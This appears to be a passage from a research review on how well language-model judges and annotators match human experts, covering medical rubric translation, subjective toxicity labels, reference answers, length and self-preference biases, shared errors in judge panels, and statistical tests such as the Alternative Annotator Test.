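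GPT-5.5 was good at replacing one name with another, such as a foreign helpline with a Japanese one, but that isn't always enough. For example, the team briefed the physicians with a case about cough syrup, originally in Italian, in which one criterion deducts points for a statement about the syrup's ingredients. Suppose the Italian syrup lacks an ingredient, and an answer loses points for listing it. If an editor swaps in the name of a Japanese syrup that contains the ingredient, the criterion still reads naturally but penalises a true statement. To preserve the criterion's purpose, the editor has to look up what the Japanese syrup contains and change which claim loses points.

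GPT-5.5 could do some of this work because it could search the web. Its instructions allowed it to substitute a drug only if the ingredient, form, legal status and purpose matched. Otherwise, it had to refer the criterion to a physician.

Hisada and colleagues conclude that specialists were essential for changing point values, splitting criteria that combined several demands, and deleting redundant or inappropriate criteria. This conclusion partly reflects the study's design, because the instructions barred GPT-5.5 from making any of these edits. The study shows that the edits were necessary, but it doesn't show that a model would have been unable to make them.

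Some of the problems clearly required medical judgment. In a case of postpartum depression, the original rubric awarded seven points for suggesting that the patient split or skip doses of an antidepressant, and deducted ten for recommending this without consulting a psychiatrist. GPT-5.5 flagged the contradiction. Physicians resolved it by making the first criterion a ten-point penalty too, because stopping an antidepressant without supervision risks withdrawal and relapse. About a third of the problems the reviewers found came from the original rubrics, so even criteria written by physicians needed checking.

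The hardest errors to catch looked Japanese on the surface. Five criteria still contained foreign assumptions when they reached the reviewers. One named a Japanese institution in place of a foreign one, although the service does not exist in Japan. Both the model and the first specialist had missed these assumptions, so one expert's approval was not enough.

Two reviewers may not be enough either. They flagged 65 criteria between them, but the published counts imply that they agreed on at most three. Either many of the objections were matters of taste, or each reviewer missed most of what the other noticed, in which case a third reviewer would probably have found more.

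## Offence, toxicity and other labels that depend on who is asked

Whether a joke is offensive depends on the people who hear it. Whether a comment is toxic, a chatbot's reply is inappropriate or one answer is more helpful than another also depends at least partly on people's views, whereas a drug dose is dangerous or safe whatever patients think of it. When the right label depends on people's views, an annotator gets it wrong by misjudging those views. Developers often don't specify whose views they mean.

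### One person, the average and the spread

A label can stand for one person's view, the average view of a group, or the full spread of views within it. Suppose ten people rate a joke from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very offensive). Five give it a 1 and five give it a 5, and three models try to predict the ratings:

| Prediction | Chance of matching a given person | Error in the average | Share of the spread predicted correctly |
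|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives a 3 | 0% | 0 points | 0% |
| Everyone gives a 5 | 50% | 2 points | 50% |
| Half give a 1 and half a 5, at random | 50% | 0 points | 100% |

Suppose half the annotators rate a comment 1 for offensiveness and the other half rate it 5. A model that predicts 3 matches the average exactly but matches no annotator's rating. A model that predicts the even split gets the whole distribution right, but it is no better at guessing one person's rating than a model that always predicts 1, which is two points off the average.

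With yes-or-no labels, the share of people who answer yes determines both the average and the spread. A model can report that share only if asked for it. If it has to answer "toxic" or "not toxic", it gives the same answer when 55% of people object as when everyone does.

### Estimating a group's average view

*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model can estimate a group's average view better than people can, even people who belong to the group. The study used 120 online comments, each rated for toxicity by about 55 women and 54 men, and added ratings from about 15 non-binary people per comment. The reference label was the share of each group that called a comment toxic or very toxic. Other people, who had not seen these ratings, estimated what percentage of a group would find each comment toxic, and the models made the same estimates.

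A single estimate from a GPT model had a lower error than a single person's estimate for all three groups. People tended to underestimate how many members of a group would object, and their estimates varied much more than a model's repeated estimates did. One model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five direct labels, where members of the group said whether they themselves found the comment toxic.

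The argument behind this result is statistical. If k annotators each estimate the group's average and someone averages their estimates, the expected squared error is

μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k

Here μ is the bias the annotators share, V is the variance of their individual errors, and γ is the correlation between those errors. Adding annotators shrinks only the last term. A model has a small V, so it does well when k is small, but asking it again adds little. Direct labels have a large V, but they are unbiased if the people are a fair sample of the group. In that case, enough of them will always beat a biased model.

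Suppose 70% of women find a comment toxic. If we estimate that share from one randomly chosen woman's yes or no, we are off by either 30 or 70 points, for an average squared error of 0.21. A model's estimate of 50% is off by 20 points, for a squared error of 0.04. We would need to average the answers of at least six women to get a lower expected squared error than the model's.

Much of the models' advantage over a single direct label therefore comes from answering with a percentage, since a yes or a no can't be close to 70%. If the comments' true shares are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, answering 50% every time without reading the comments is as accurate as averaging two direct labels. The models' estimates are as accurate as averaging three to five, so they beat this baseline, but by less than they beat a single label. The comparison with people who also estimated percentages is fairer,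 and the models were more accurate there too.

Amin and colleagues also suggest that outsiders do badly because their mistakes can push an estimate in the same direction. A man estimating women's views may think of women who are harder to offend than most, and may also lean towards his own higher threshold. If each mistake lowers his estimate by 10 points, the squared error is twice what two unrelated mistakes of that size would produce on average. People estimated other groups' views less accurately than their own group's, especially when women estimated men's, while the model's error changed little from group to group. These results fit the explanation but don't confirm it, because the study could not measure the two kinds of mistake separately.

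### Where the estimates get worse

Amin and colleagues expect models to do best with broad groups, small budgets and tasks where the available human annotators are outsiders. They expect people to do better on small, close-knit groups that appear rarely in training data. They tested these limits on DICES, a 2023 dataset in which more than 100 people rated each chatbot conversation for safety. All 16 models became less accurate as the target group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black or Latino women. But several became more accurate as it narrowed from Generation Z to Generation Z men without a college education.

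Some of the loss may come from the reference labels. With a little over 100 raters per conversation, a group defined by three traits may contain only a handful of people, whose average is a noisy reference label. The toxicity data have a milder version of this problem. If 70% of a large group objects to a comment, a sample of 15 will typically miss that share by 12 points and a sample of 55 by 6 points. This sampling error could explain why the models seemed slightly worse on non-binary people's views.

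A model can also get a group's average roughly right without capturing what is distinctive about the group, because most groups agree about most comments. The researchers checked whether annotators could predict which comments two groups would see differently. For men and non-binary people, the correlation between predicted and actual differences was 0.31 for human annotators from those groups and below 0.08 for three of the models. The p-values were between 0.02 and 0.03, which is modest evidence given that 19 models were tested. For women and men, the best models did as well as people. Movva and colleagues (2024) similarly found that models rating conversational safety approximated the crowd's average but did poorly on differences between groups.

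Reasoning made some models worse at predicting people's ratings. One comment called all men trash, and 89% of non-binary raters found it toxic. Qwen3 32B estimated 42%, reasoning that non-binary people were not the target. It was applying a definition of toxicity instead of predicting what the raters would say. Doing this usually lowers the estimate, so it helped a smaller Qwen3 model whose estimates had been too high.

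Alignment training cut the variance of Gemma 3 12B's estimates by a factor of about 33 but raised their average bias from 1 point to 10.

### Predicting how people will split

Models have mostly done badly in tests of whether they can predict disagreement among annotators. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) gave models ranging from 8 to 671 billion parameters the original annotation guidelines for hate speech, emotion and helpfulness, and had them predict the share of annotators who would choose a label.

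On items where at least a third of annotators were in the minority, reasoning models beat comparable ordinary models in only 18% of comparisons. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases where the two kinds of model diverged. In 85% of them, the reasoning model's answer relied on the assumption that everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way, while the ordinary model's answer took into account how people's backgrounds might differ. Something similar happened with the comment about men. But ordinary models usually did better with step-by-step reasoning, so reasoning itself may not be the problem. The researchers suspect the cause is training on problems with one checkable answer.

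Even the best language models missed the true share by 16 to 18 points on average on these divided items. Answering 50% every time would have missed by at most 17 points, and by only 10 on an item that split five annotators three to two. The comparison is harsh because the models had no information that the researchers had picked only divisive items, but it shows how often they failed to identify an item as divisive. Small models trained on thousands of human labels came closer to the true share on four of the five datasets.

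Asking a model directly for the share of people who would choose a label worked better in over 90% of comparisons than asking it for a label ten times and counting the answers. Counting the votes of different models also reproduces human disagreement poorly. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models label 1,000 comments as toxic or not, and compared the models' split with that of at least 50 people per comment. The 32 votes reproduced the human split about as well as 1.5 randomly chosen human votes would have.

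That figure is very low. The researchers picked equal numbers of comments from five bands of toxicity. If the shares were spread evenly across those bands, answering 50% for every comment or always naming the human majority's label would each be worth about two human votes. When every model in a panel chooses the most likely label, the panel will look nearly unanimous about a comment that divides people 60 to 40. The 32 models also tended to make the same mistakes. On three tasks about whether one sentence supports another, Li and colleagues estimated that an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only 2.4 to 4.0 human votes.

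Newer work has not changed the general picture much. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Kulmizev and colleagues, which found that the spread of models' labels only partly matched human disagreement and differed between models. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) proposes adjusting models' predicted distributions towards people's, which requires repeated human labels.

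### Whether models side with some groups

A model that correctly predicts the average person's label may still match some groups better than others. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash with about 220,000 human labels from five datasets on offensive language and hate speech. Most differences between groups appeared in some datasets and disappeared or reversed in others. But in all five, both models' labels correlated less with Black annotators' average ratings than with White annotators'. For GPT-4o mini, the gap in correlation ranged from 0.05 to 0.25.

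White annotators were also the largest group in every dataset, so their averages contain less noise and would correlate better with any sensible set of labels. Part of the gap may therefore come from group size rather than from the models. By one rough measure, gender and ethnicity together explained only 1.5% of the variation in whether a model matched an individual label. Adding how difficult the text was, how readily the annotator saw offence and how much the annotator's group agreed raised this to 21%.

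In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) tested three models on four tasks and reached the more reassuring conclusion that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern. They estimated that a model was at most about 5% more likely to agree with one demographic group than another, and the favoured group changed from task to task. How much the annotators disagreed with each other predicted the models' agreement with them far better than demographics did.

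That goes too far, because Brown and colleagues put all non-white annotators in one category, which would hide the pattern Alipour and colleagues found. In one dataset that both teams used, GPT-4o mini's correlation was 0.66 with White annotators, 0.65 with Asian annotators and 0.41 with Black annotators. An average can also hide where the disagreements fall. An average gap of five points could come from a gap of 50 points on a tenth of the comments, such as those written in a particular dialect, and no gap on the rest.

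### Items, annotators or the task

Disagreement about which answer is more helpful or harmless can come from the items, the annotators or how the task is set up. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tried to separate the three. They took 720 pairs of chatbot answers from Anthropic's preference data and had 33 graduate students judge them twice, once by rating each answer from 1 to 5 and once by choosing the better answer and saying how much better it was. The same two students judged each pair both times.

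Developers usually collect preferences because they think people find comparing easier than rating. The students agreed about equally well on both tasks, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for preferences. But the preference implied by a student's ratings matched that student's stated preference only 60% of the time, counting "no preference" as a separate answer.

The items that caused serious disagreement also changed with the task. About 10% of ratings and 13% of preferences were far apart, but the two sets of disputed items overlapped by only 25%. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous regardless of how the question is asked, and that difficulty depends more on task design than on the item.

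The evidence for the second half of this is weak. With only two annotators per item, chance strongly affects which items look disputed. If disagreement didn't depend on the item, the overlap would be about 11%, so 25% suggests that some items are harder. The students also never repeated the same task, so nobody knows how much of the change came from the new format and how much from ordinary inconsistency. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, which would make both problems worse.

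The study also used language models as annotators. Pairs of models agreed with each other much more than the students did, with weighted kappas of 0.75 or higher when the researchers inferred preferences from the probabilities each model assigned to the two answers. The models' disagreements were almost uncorrelated with the students' (about 0.1). In Nakamura and colleagues' political data, by contrast, people and models had trouble with the same texts. That study used explicit codebooks and mostly newer models, while the largest model in the student study had 8 billion parameters, so the student study's result may not apply to current models.

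### Who the expert is

As with moral questions, there is no licensed expert on how a community receives a remark. The obvious alternative is to ask a member, who can often explain what a phrase means within the community. *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) warns that annotators without this context may misread language meant for other members, and that better instructions can't easily fix this. Model judges may have the same weakness, since *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* concludes that they are better suited to obvious warning signs than to meanings that depend on context.

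Belonging to a group does not make someone an expert on how many of its members would object to a text. Amin and colleagues found that annotators misjudged even their own groups. The best evidence is a survey of the group, and a model's estimate is a substitute for a small survey. But as Amin and colleagues acknowledge, a community affected by a moderation rule may have a claim to be consulted even if a model could accurately predict its answer.

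Averaging labels can remove the information a safety classifier needs. Suppose 100 people judge a remark about a minority, and ten of them belong to that minority. Nine of those ten find the remark hostile, as do nine of the other 90. Only 18% of the group finds it hostile, so a majority vote labels it safe, and a classifier trained on such labels learns that similar remarks are acceptable. Outsiders can also outvote a community that finds its own slang harmless, in which case the classifier learns to delete that slang.

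Replacing an older classifier with a language model may improve accuracy without accounting for how labels depend on who is asked. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), two widely used toxicity classifiers, Detoxify and Perspective, underrated toxicity by 1.03 and 0.82 points on average, and most language-model judges were closer to the human ratings. But the study still used a single human score for each sentence as the target.

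Training a reward model on individual votes, rather than only the majority label, preserves how contested a choice was. If 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B and all their votes go into training, the best-fitting difference in reward is 0.41, because σ(0.41) is 0.60. If the developer keeps only the majority label, A appears to win unanimously and training pushes the difference as high as it can. In both cases, an assistant trained to maximise the reward will learn to give everyone A, including the 40% who preferred B.

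Serving both sides requires a record of who preferred what. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of methods for modelling disagreement, describes systems that learn a profile of each annotator and can then predict one person's response, the split on one item or the views of a population. These systems need several labels per item from identifiable people, an expense developers hoped to avoid by using a model. A cheaper compromise is to have a model estimate what share of each relevant group would object, and to spend the budget for human annotation on small groups and on items where the estimates are near the cut-off or differ widely between groups.

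## Controlled experiments on why models diverge from experts

Most of the studies so far measured how often models and experts disagree, then looked for causes in the pattern. Experiments can identify causes more directly by changing one thing and holding the rest fixed, as the tests of revised codebooks did with written instructions. Researchers have tested four other causes this way: missing knowledge, standards learned from laypeople, surface features such as length, and errors that models share.

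### Marking a question the judge cannot answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can mark answers to a question that it cannot answer correctly itself. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with full answers, spending about an hour on each. The team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each answer right or wrong. The financial professionals marked the finance answers.

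Five of the models then acted as judges. In one task, they had to pick the correct answer from a pair in which one was right and the other wrong. They worked with no reference answer, with an answer they had written themselves, or with the human-written one. The human marks also showed which questions each judge could answer, so the team could split the results. The figures for three of the judges are kappas with the human verdicts:

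| Judge | Had it answered the question correctly? | No reference | Its own answer | Human-written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

GPT-4o's kappa rose from 0.30 to 0.83 when the reference changed but the questions and answers stayed the same. Questions that a model gets wrong are probably harder to mark for other reasons too, but those reasons can't explain this rise. Having the judge solve the problem first did not help on questions it got wrong, because it then compared answers with its own mistake. Rewording the instructions made no meaningful difference either.

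The people marking the answers had also seen the human-written references, so some of the improvement may come from judges and people relying on the same references. A further test suggests that this explains only a small part of the improvement. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' kappa with people was 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answer and 0.69 with the human one. The last two figures are within each other's margin of error. An expert may therefore only need to check a model's draft answer, which is less work than writing one. The check is still necessary, because 15 of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 wrote for the MT-Bench questions had a wrong result or invalid reasoning.

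All of these judges date from 2024. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, ran a similar test with newer models, which marked 1,151 answers to school and textbook physics questions. The table gives the average gap between a model's mark and the human markers' majority, as a share of the marks available:

| Marker | No solution | Correct solution | False solution |
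|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 |
| Average of the five marks | 0.127 | 0.083 | 0.316 |

Giving the models a correct solution reduced every model's error, by 10% for Grok and 46% for Claude. Missing knowledge may not fully explain the original errors, because the models got stricter instructions along with the solution. Stronger models need the solution less often, but a developer without an answer key cannot tell which questions a model can answer without help.

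### Following a wrong or incomplete answer key

The false solutions in the physics test contained a planted mistake, such as a flipped sign or a result ten times too large. Every model's error was much higher with these solutions than with no solution. Yeadon and colleagues correctly conclude that the models deferred to the solution instead of checking the physics, but the models were following their instructions, which were to mark strictly by comparison with the solution.

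Older models often did the reverse and ignored the answer key. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones, such as Joyce John II for the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, and told 13 model judges to mark answers strictly against them. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what it would have scored by rejecting every answer. It often rejected answers that matched the altered reference. When the replacement matched the judge's own answer, accuracy barely changed, so the judges could do the task but gave their own answers more weight than the reference.

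Worked examples, more detailed instructions and prompts to reason step by step did little to fix this, but using a different model helped much more. On the same science questions, Qwen3-30B lost 49 points and its reasoning version lost 14, while GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. GPT-5's results don't support the paper's claim that the failure is a fundamental limitation of model judges.

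Newer models therefore seem to follow an answer key more faithfully, so mistakes in the key do more harm. A developer can't assume that a strong judge will correct for a bad reference. Neither experiment tested whether the judges would have flagged the mistakes if told they could.

Answer keys can also be incomplete. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a judge marked 624 answers to factual questions against lists of accepted answers. It wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the lists omitted valid answers. On 26 correct answers missing from the lists, judges gave average scores of about 0.3 with the list alone and 0.65 to 0.78 with facts retrieved from elsewhere. The Polish medical judges made the same mistake when a question had a second reasonable reading. A match with the reference is therefore good evidence of a correct answer, but a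 mismatch is much weaker evidence of an error.

Giving a model judge a reference answer helps most when a question has only one right answer. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a reference raised a judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and wrong answers) from 0.645 to 0.919 on a set of factual questions. Part of that gain is mechanical, because a correct answer usually repeats the reference. For news articles, which can be summarized well in many ways, a human-written reference summary seemed to make the judge flag more correct sentences, although the increase was significant under only one of two scoring methods (p = 0.047 and 0.133). References are therefore least useful for open-ended work such as treatment plans or legal arguments, where the expert's judgment is hardest to replace.

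### Whether models side with laypeople

A model may judge answers by different criteria from an expert's, even when it has the relevant facts. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, had ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists choose the better of two chatbot answers to 25 questions in their own field. GPT-4 chose between the same pairs of answers, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt to act as an expert. Ten laypeople per field later compared the same answers.

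| Agreement on which answer was better | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 as an "expert", with experts | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 with laypeople | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 as an "expert", with laypeople | 76% | 76% |

The written explanations suggest why the experts and GPT-4 disagreed. The experts tended to prefer short, simple answers, while GPT-4 often treated the more detailed answer as clearer. One psychologist praised a brief reply because a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder might find more information worrying. Another called a reply harmful because it told someone what condition they probably had based on a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 tended to miss such problems. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that it had learned lay standards because the people who rate answers for alignment training are mostly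 laypeople.

These results are weaker evidence than they appear. All of GPT-4's agreement rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests that each rate is based on one verdict for each of the 25 questions. If so, the expert prompt changed the net number of matches by one in each field. The paper reports p < 0.0001 for the difference between laypeople and experts, but comparing 20 matches out of 25 with 16 out of 25 gives a p-value of about 0.2, and pooling the two fields gives about 0.05. With the expert prompt, GPT-4's agreement with psychologists on which answer was clearer also fell from 70% to 40%, but this is based on only about ten comparisons.

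*What Users Cannot See*, a 2026 study of emotional support, makes a similar three-way comparison with current models. GPT-5.6 replied to people's posts about their problems, playing a friend, a therapist or no particular role. Two clinically trained raters, 94 laypeople and two model judges (Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-Max) then scored replies on three qualities: Soothe (comforting the user), Reframe (offering another way to see the situation) and Endorse (agreeing with the user's view of events or of other people). The figures are weighted kappas, using the average score where there were several raters.

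| | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with trained raters | 0.67–0.72 | 0.65–0.71 | 0.63–0.65 |
| Models with laypeople | 0.40–0.42 | 0.30–0.39 | 0.34–0.40 |
| Laypeople with trained raters | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

Here the models agreed more with the trained raters than with the lay raters. Noise accounts for some of the gap, since each reply had only about three lay ratings and those often conflicted. On Endorse, the lay average was so unreliable that even a perfect judge would have correlated with it at only about 0.45. On Soothe and Reframe, that limit on the correlation is above 0.7, so noise can't explain the whole gap.

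The newer result neither supports the claim that models generally side with laypeople nor refutes the older finding. GPT-4 had to say which answer was better overall, whereas the 2026 judges applied a detailed rubric that a clinical psychologist had helped write, so they did not have to choose their own standards. The lay raters also had a version of the rubric, but their majority still missed 12 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained raters had found. They rated the friend's and the therapist's replies as about equally helpful, although the friend's replies endorsed the user's views more often.

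To test the older claim on current models, researchers would have to ask the models which reply is better, without giving them a rubric, and compare their choices with those of clinicians and laypeople. Until someone does this, it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the rubric and how much from stronger models. If it comes from the rubric, this remedy works only for standards that experts can state.

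A prompt can also bring a judge's scores closer to experts' scores without improving its judgment. Yeadon and colleagues had the same five models mark 55 sets of physics essays out of 100. Adding sample essays with their human marks reduced the models' average errors from 9.6–25.1 points to 3.0–5.9 points, but the models still ranked the essays in an order almost unrelated to the human one. Giving every set the human average of 66 would have produced an error of only 2 or 3 points, by a rough calculation from the published figures. The human markers barely agreed on the order themselves (average rank correlation 0.054), so the essays could not have shown whether a model had good judgment.

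### Length, formatting and tone

Length, formatting and a confident tone can all make a bad answer look better. Krumdick and colleagues cite earlier studies in which length, order and tone influenced model judges. They also cite Feuer and colleagues (2025), who found that judges often overlooked whether an answer was correct when they rated its quality. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a RAND tool for testing judges, still lists a preference for long answers among the concerns about current practice.

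The effect of answer order is the simplest of these to test and correct, because an answer's position has no bearing on its quality. Researchers can run each comparison twice with the answers swapped and treat a changed verdict as a tie, as Krumdick and colleagues did. The audits by Norman and colleagues and at the German hospital showed that newer models still need this check.

Length is harder to deal with because a longer answer may be better. In the emotional-support study, the therapist's replies scored higher than the friend's for Soothe, but the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for length. The judges may have rewarded length itself, or the longer replies may have contained more comfort. If they did contain more comfort, adjusting for length would remove something that clinicians value. GPT-4's preference for detail in dietetics is ambiguous in the same way, because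 the answers it preferred differed from the others in content as well as length.

A cleaner experiment would be to pad an answer with sentences that add nothing and have experts and judges score both versions. If only the judge's score rises, the judge has a length bias. If the experts' scores rise too, the judge shares their length bias, and agreeing more closely with them would not make it better. The same design would work for tone, by rewriting a hesitant answer as a confident one, and for formatting, by turning a paragraph into a list.

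A reference answer can help a judge catch mistakes in fluent writing, because the judge can compare the facts. It isn't always enough, as GPT-4o's marking of the Polish procurement exam showed. Asking the judge about one specific point at a time probably works better, since polished style can't make up for a missing warning or legal issue, but an expert still has to choose the points.

### Preference for similar models

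Models also tend to overrate answers from models like themselves. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how alike two models are with κₚ, a version of kappa. It compares how often the models give the same answer, calculated from the probabilities they assign to each option, with how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. For example, two models that each get 80% of four-option questions right would agree 65% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated. If they actually agree 80% of the time, κₚ is 0.42, which means they make many of the same mistakes.

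Nine judges marked open-ended answers from 39 models without seeing the solutions. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%).

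Shared errors could also produce this apparent favouritism. If a judge and another model make the same mistake, the judge will mark the other model's wrong answer correct, even if it can't identify which model wrote it. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by using one model's answers as the key for marking others. Models weaker than the judge scored too high, especially those from the same company, because some of their mistakes matched the judge's. Models stronger than the judge scored too low because they lost marks whenever they were right and the judge was wrong, so a judge is least suitable for measuring models more accurate than itself.

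The finance experiment supports the same conclusion. Judges wrongly accepted their own incorrect answers more often than other models' incorrect answers. The gap was largest when they had no reference or one they had written themselves, and smaller when they had a human-written one. A human-written reference supplies knowledge but doesn't hide who wrote an answer, so much of the apparent self-preference was probably a failure to notice the mistake. Using a judge from another company helps with bias that arises because the judge and the answering model are related, but not with mistakes that most models make.

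### Why a panel cannot vote away a shared error

Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on four-option exam questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would produce a match 33% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend.

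Some of this overlap may come from the questions. People taking the same exam would also favour the more tempting wrong options, but neither study compares the models with people. If a question's official answer is wrong, two strong models that both answer it correctly will count as sharing an error. These mislabelled questions make up a larger share of a strong model's apparent mistakes.

Models that judge medical answers also tend to make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared three language models from different companies with cheaper judges called decision models. One decision model, Jev Noul, made 92 errors on HealthBench. The language models repeated its wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were unrelated. Another judge, the Decider, made 84 errors with high confidence, and the median verdict of the three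 language models was the same wrong answer in 73 of them.

To see how shared errors affect a panel, suppose each judge is wrong on 20% of yes-or-no items. In one case, the judges' errors are all independent. In the other, every judge is wrong on the same 10% of items, and the rest of their errors are independent.

| Who decides | Wrong labels if all errors are independent | Wrong labels if half of each judge's errors are shared |
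|---|---|---|
| One judge | 20% | 20% |
| Majority of three | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| Majority of five | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Majority of a very large panel | Close to 0% | 10% |
| Three judges, with an expert deciding when they split | 0.8% | 10.1% |

Voting removes only the independent errors, so no panel in the last column can get its error rate below 10%. The bottom row, where split votes go to an expert, matters most in practice. This approach saves money and works very well when errors are independent. When errors are shared, it leaves about one label in ten wrong even if the expert is always right, because the judges agree on the same wrong labels and those items never reach the expert.

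The physics experiment shows the same thing with a mistake the researchers planted. When all five models were given the false solution, their individual errors averaged 0.320, and averaging their marks reduced this only to 0.316. On 771 university exam questions marked without solutions, the averaged marks had an error of 0.216, slightly better than a typical model's 0.224 but worse than the best model's 0.202.

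A correct reference can remove a shared error when the question has a settled answer. A better prompt can remove one when the models all misapply the same instruction, as the Polish medical judges did with harmful additions to correct answers. Stronger models make fewer errors, but the evidence so far suggests that their remaining errors are more alike. For questions without a settled answer, developers need experts to label a random sample of the items on which the models agree, as well as those on which they split. Otherwise, developers cannot estimate how many errors the models share.

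## Statistical tests for replacing an expert with a model

If a model's labels have a kappa of 0.6 with those of a panel of physicians, a hospital still has to decide whether that agreement is high enough to stop asking the physicians. Statistical tests can make the decision less arbitrary, but someone has to choose how much worse than a physician the model may be. Less ambitious methods have experts label a small random sample and use those labels to correct totals computed from the model's labels.

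### Leaving out one expert at a time

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that needs at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 items. Researchers leave out one annotator and check, for each item, whether the model's label or that annotator's label matches more of the remaining annotators' labels. For numerical scores, they check which is closer to the remaining annotators' scores. A tie counts as a success for both. They then calculate how often the model did at least as well as the annotator, and how often the annotator did at least as well as the model.

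Because a model costs so much less than an annotator, its rate doesn't have to be higher than the annotator's. Researchers first subtract an allowance, ε, from the annotator's rate. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. Researchers then run a one-sided t-test to check whether the model's rate is significantly above the reduced rate. They repeat this for each annotator, with stricter cut-offs to allow for running several tests. The model's winning rate is the share of annotators it beats, and the model passes if this is at least 0.5.

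Suppose three physicians (A, B and C) and a model label the same 100 chatbot answers as harmful or safe. The physicians are unanimous on 80 answers, and the model's label differs from theirs on 14 of those. On the other 20, two physicians outvote the third, who is A on ten answers, B on six and C on four. The model's label matches the majority's on eight of the ten answers where A is outvoted, four of the six where B is, and one of the four where C is.

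| Physician left out | Model closer to the other two | Physician closer | Tie | Model's rate | Physician's rate | p-value with ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 14 | 78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.002 |
| B | 4 | 14 | 82 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.009 |
| C | 1 | 14 | 85 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.030 |

With three tests, the cut-offs are about 0.009 for the smallest p-value, 0.018 for the middle one and 0.027 for the largest. The model therefore beats A and B but not C, which gives it a winning rate of two thirds, and it passes the test.

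Yet the model did worse than every physician in the table. It passes because the allowance, ε, is larger than the gaps between the model and the physicians, which range from 0.06 to 0.13. With ε at 0.1, the model would not beat any of the three.

### What a pass depends on

The choice of ε matters just as much with real data. When Calderon and colleagues varied it, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset above 0.3, and nearly every model failed below 0.05. Their rule of thumb sets ε highest when the annotators are experts, because experts cost the most. But mistakes on expert questions often do the most harm. Calderon and colleagues list the harm from mistakes among the reasons for choosing a different value, and for something like dangerous drug interactions that would be a reason to choose an ε close to zero.

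Even with the larger allowance, experts were the hardest annotators to replace. Six models from 2024 were tested on ten datasets, with no worked examples in their prompts. At least one model passed on eight of the datasets, and the other two were among the three that experts had labelled. On the third expert-labelled dataset, which contains ratings of chatbots' emotional support for queer teenagers, every model passed on sensitivity but failed on four of the ten criteria. Completeness was among the criteria on which the models did poorly, as it was for models judging medical answers.

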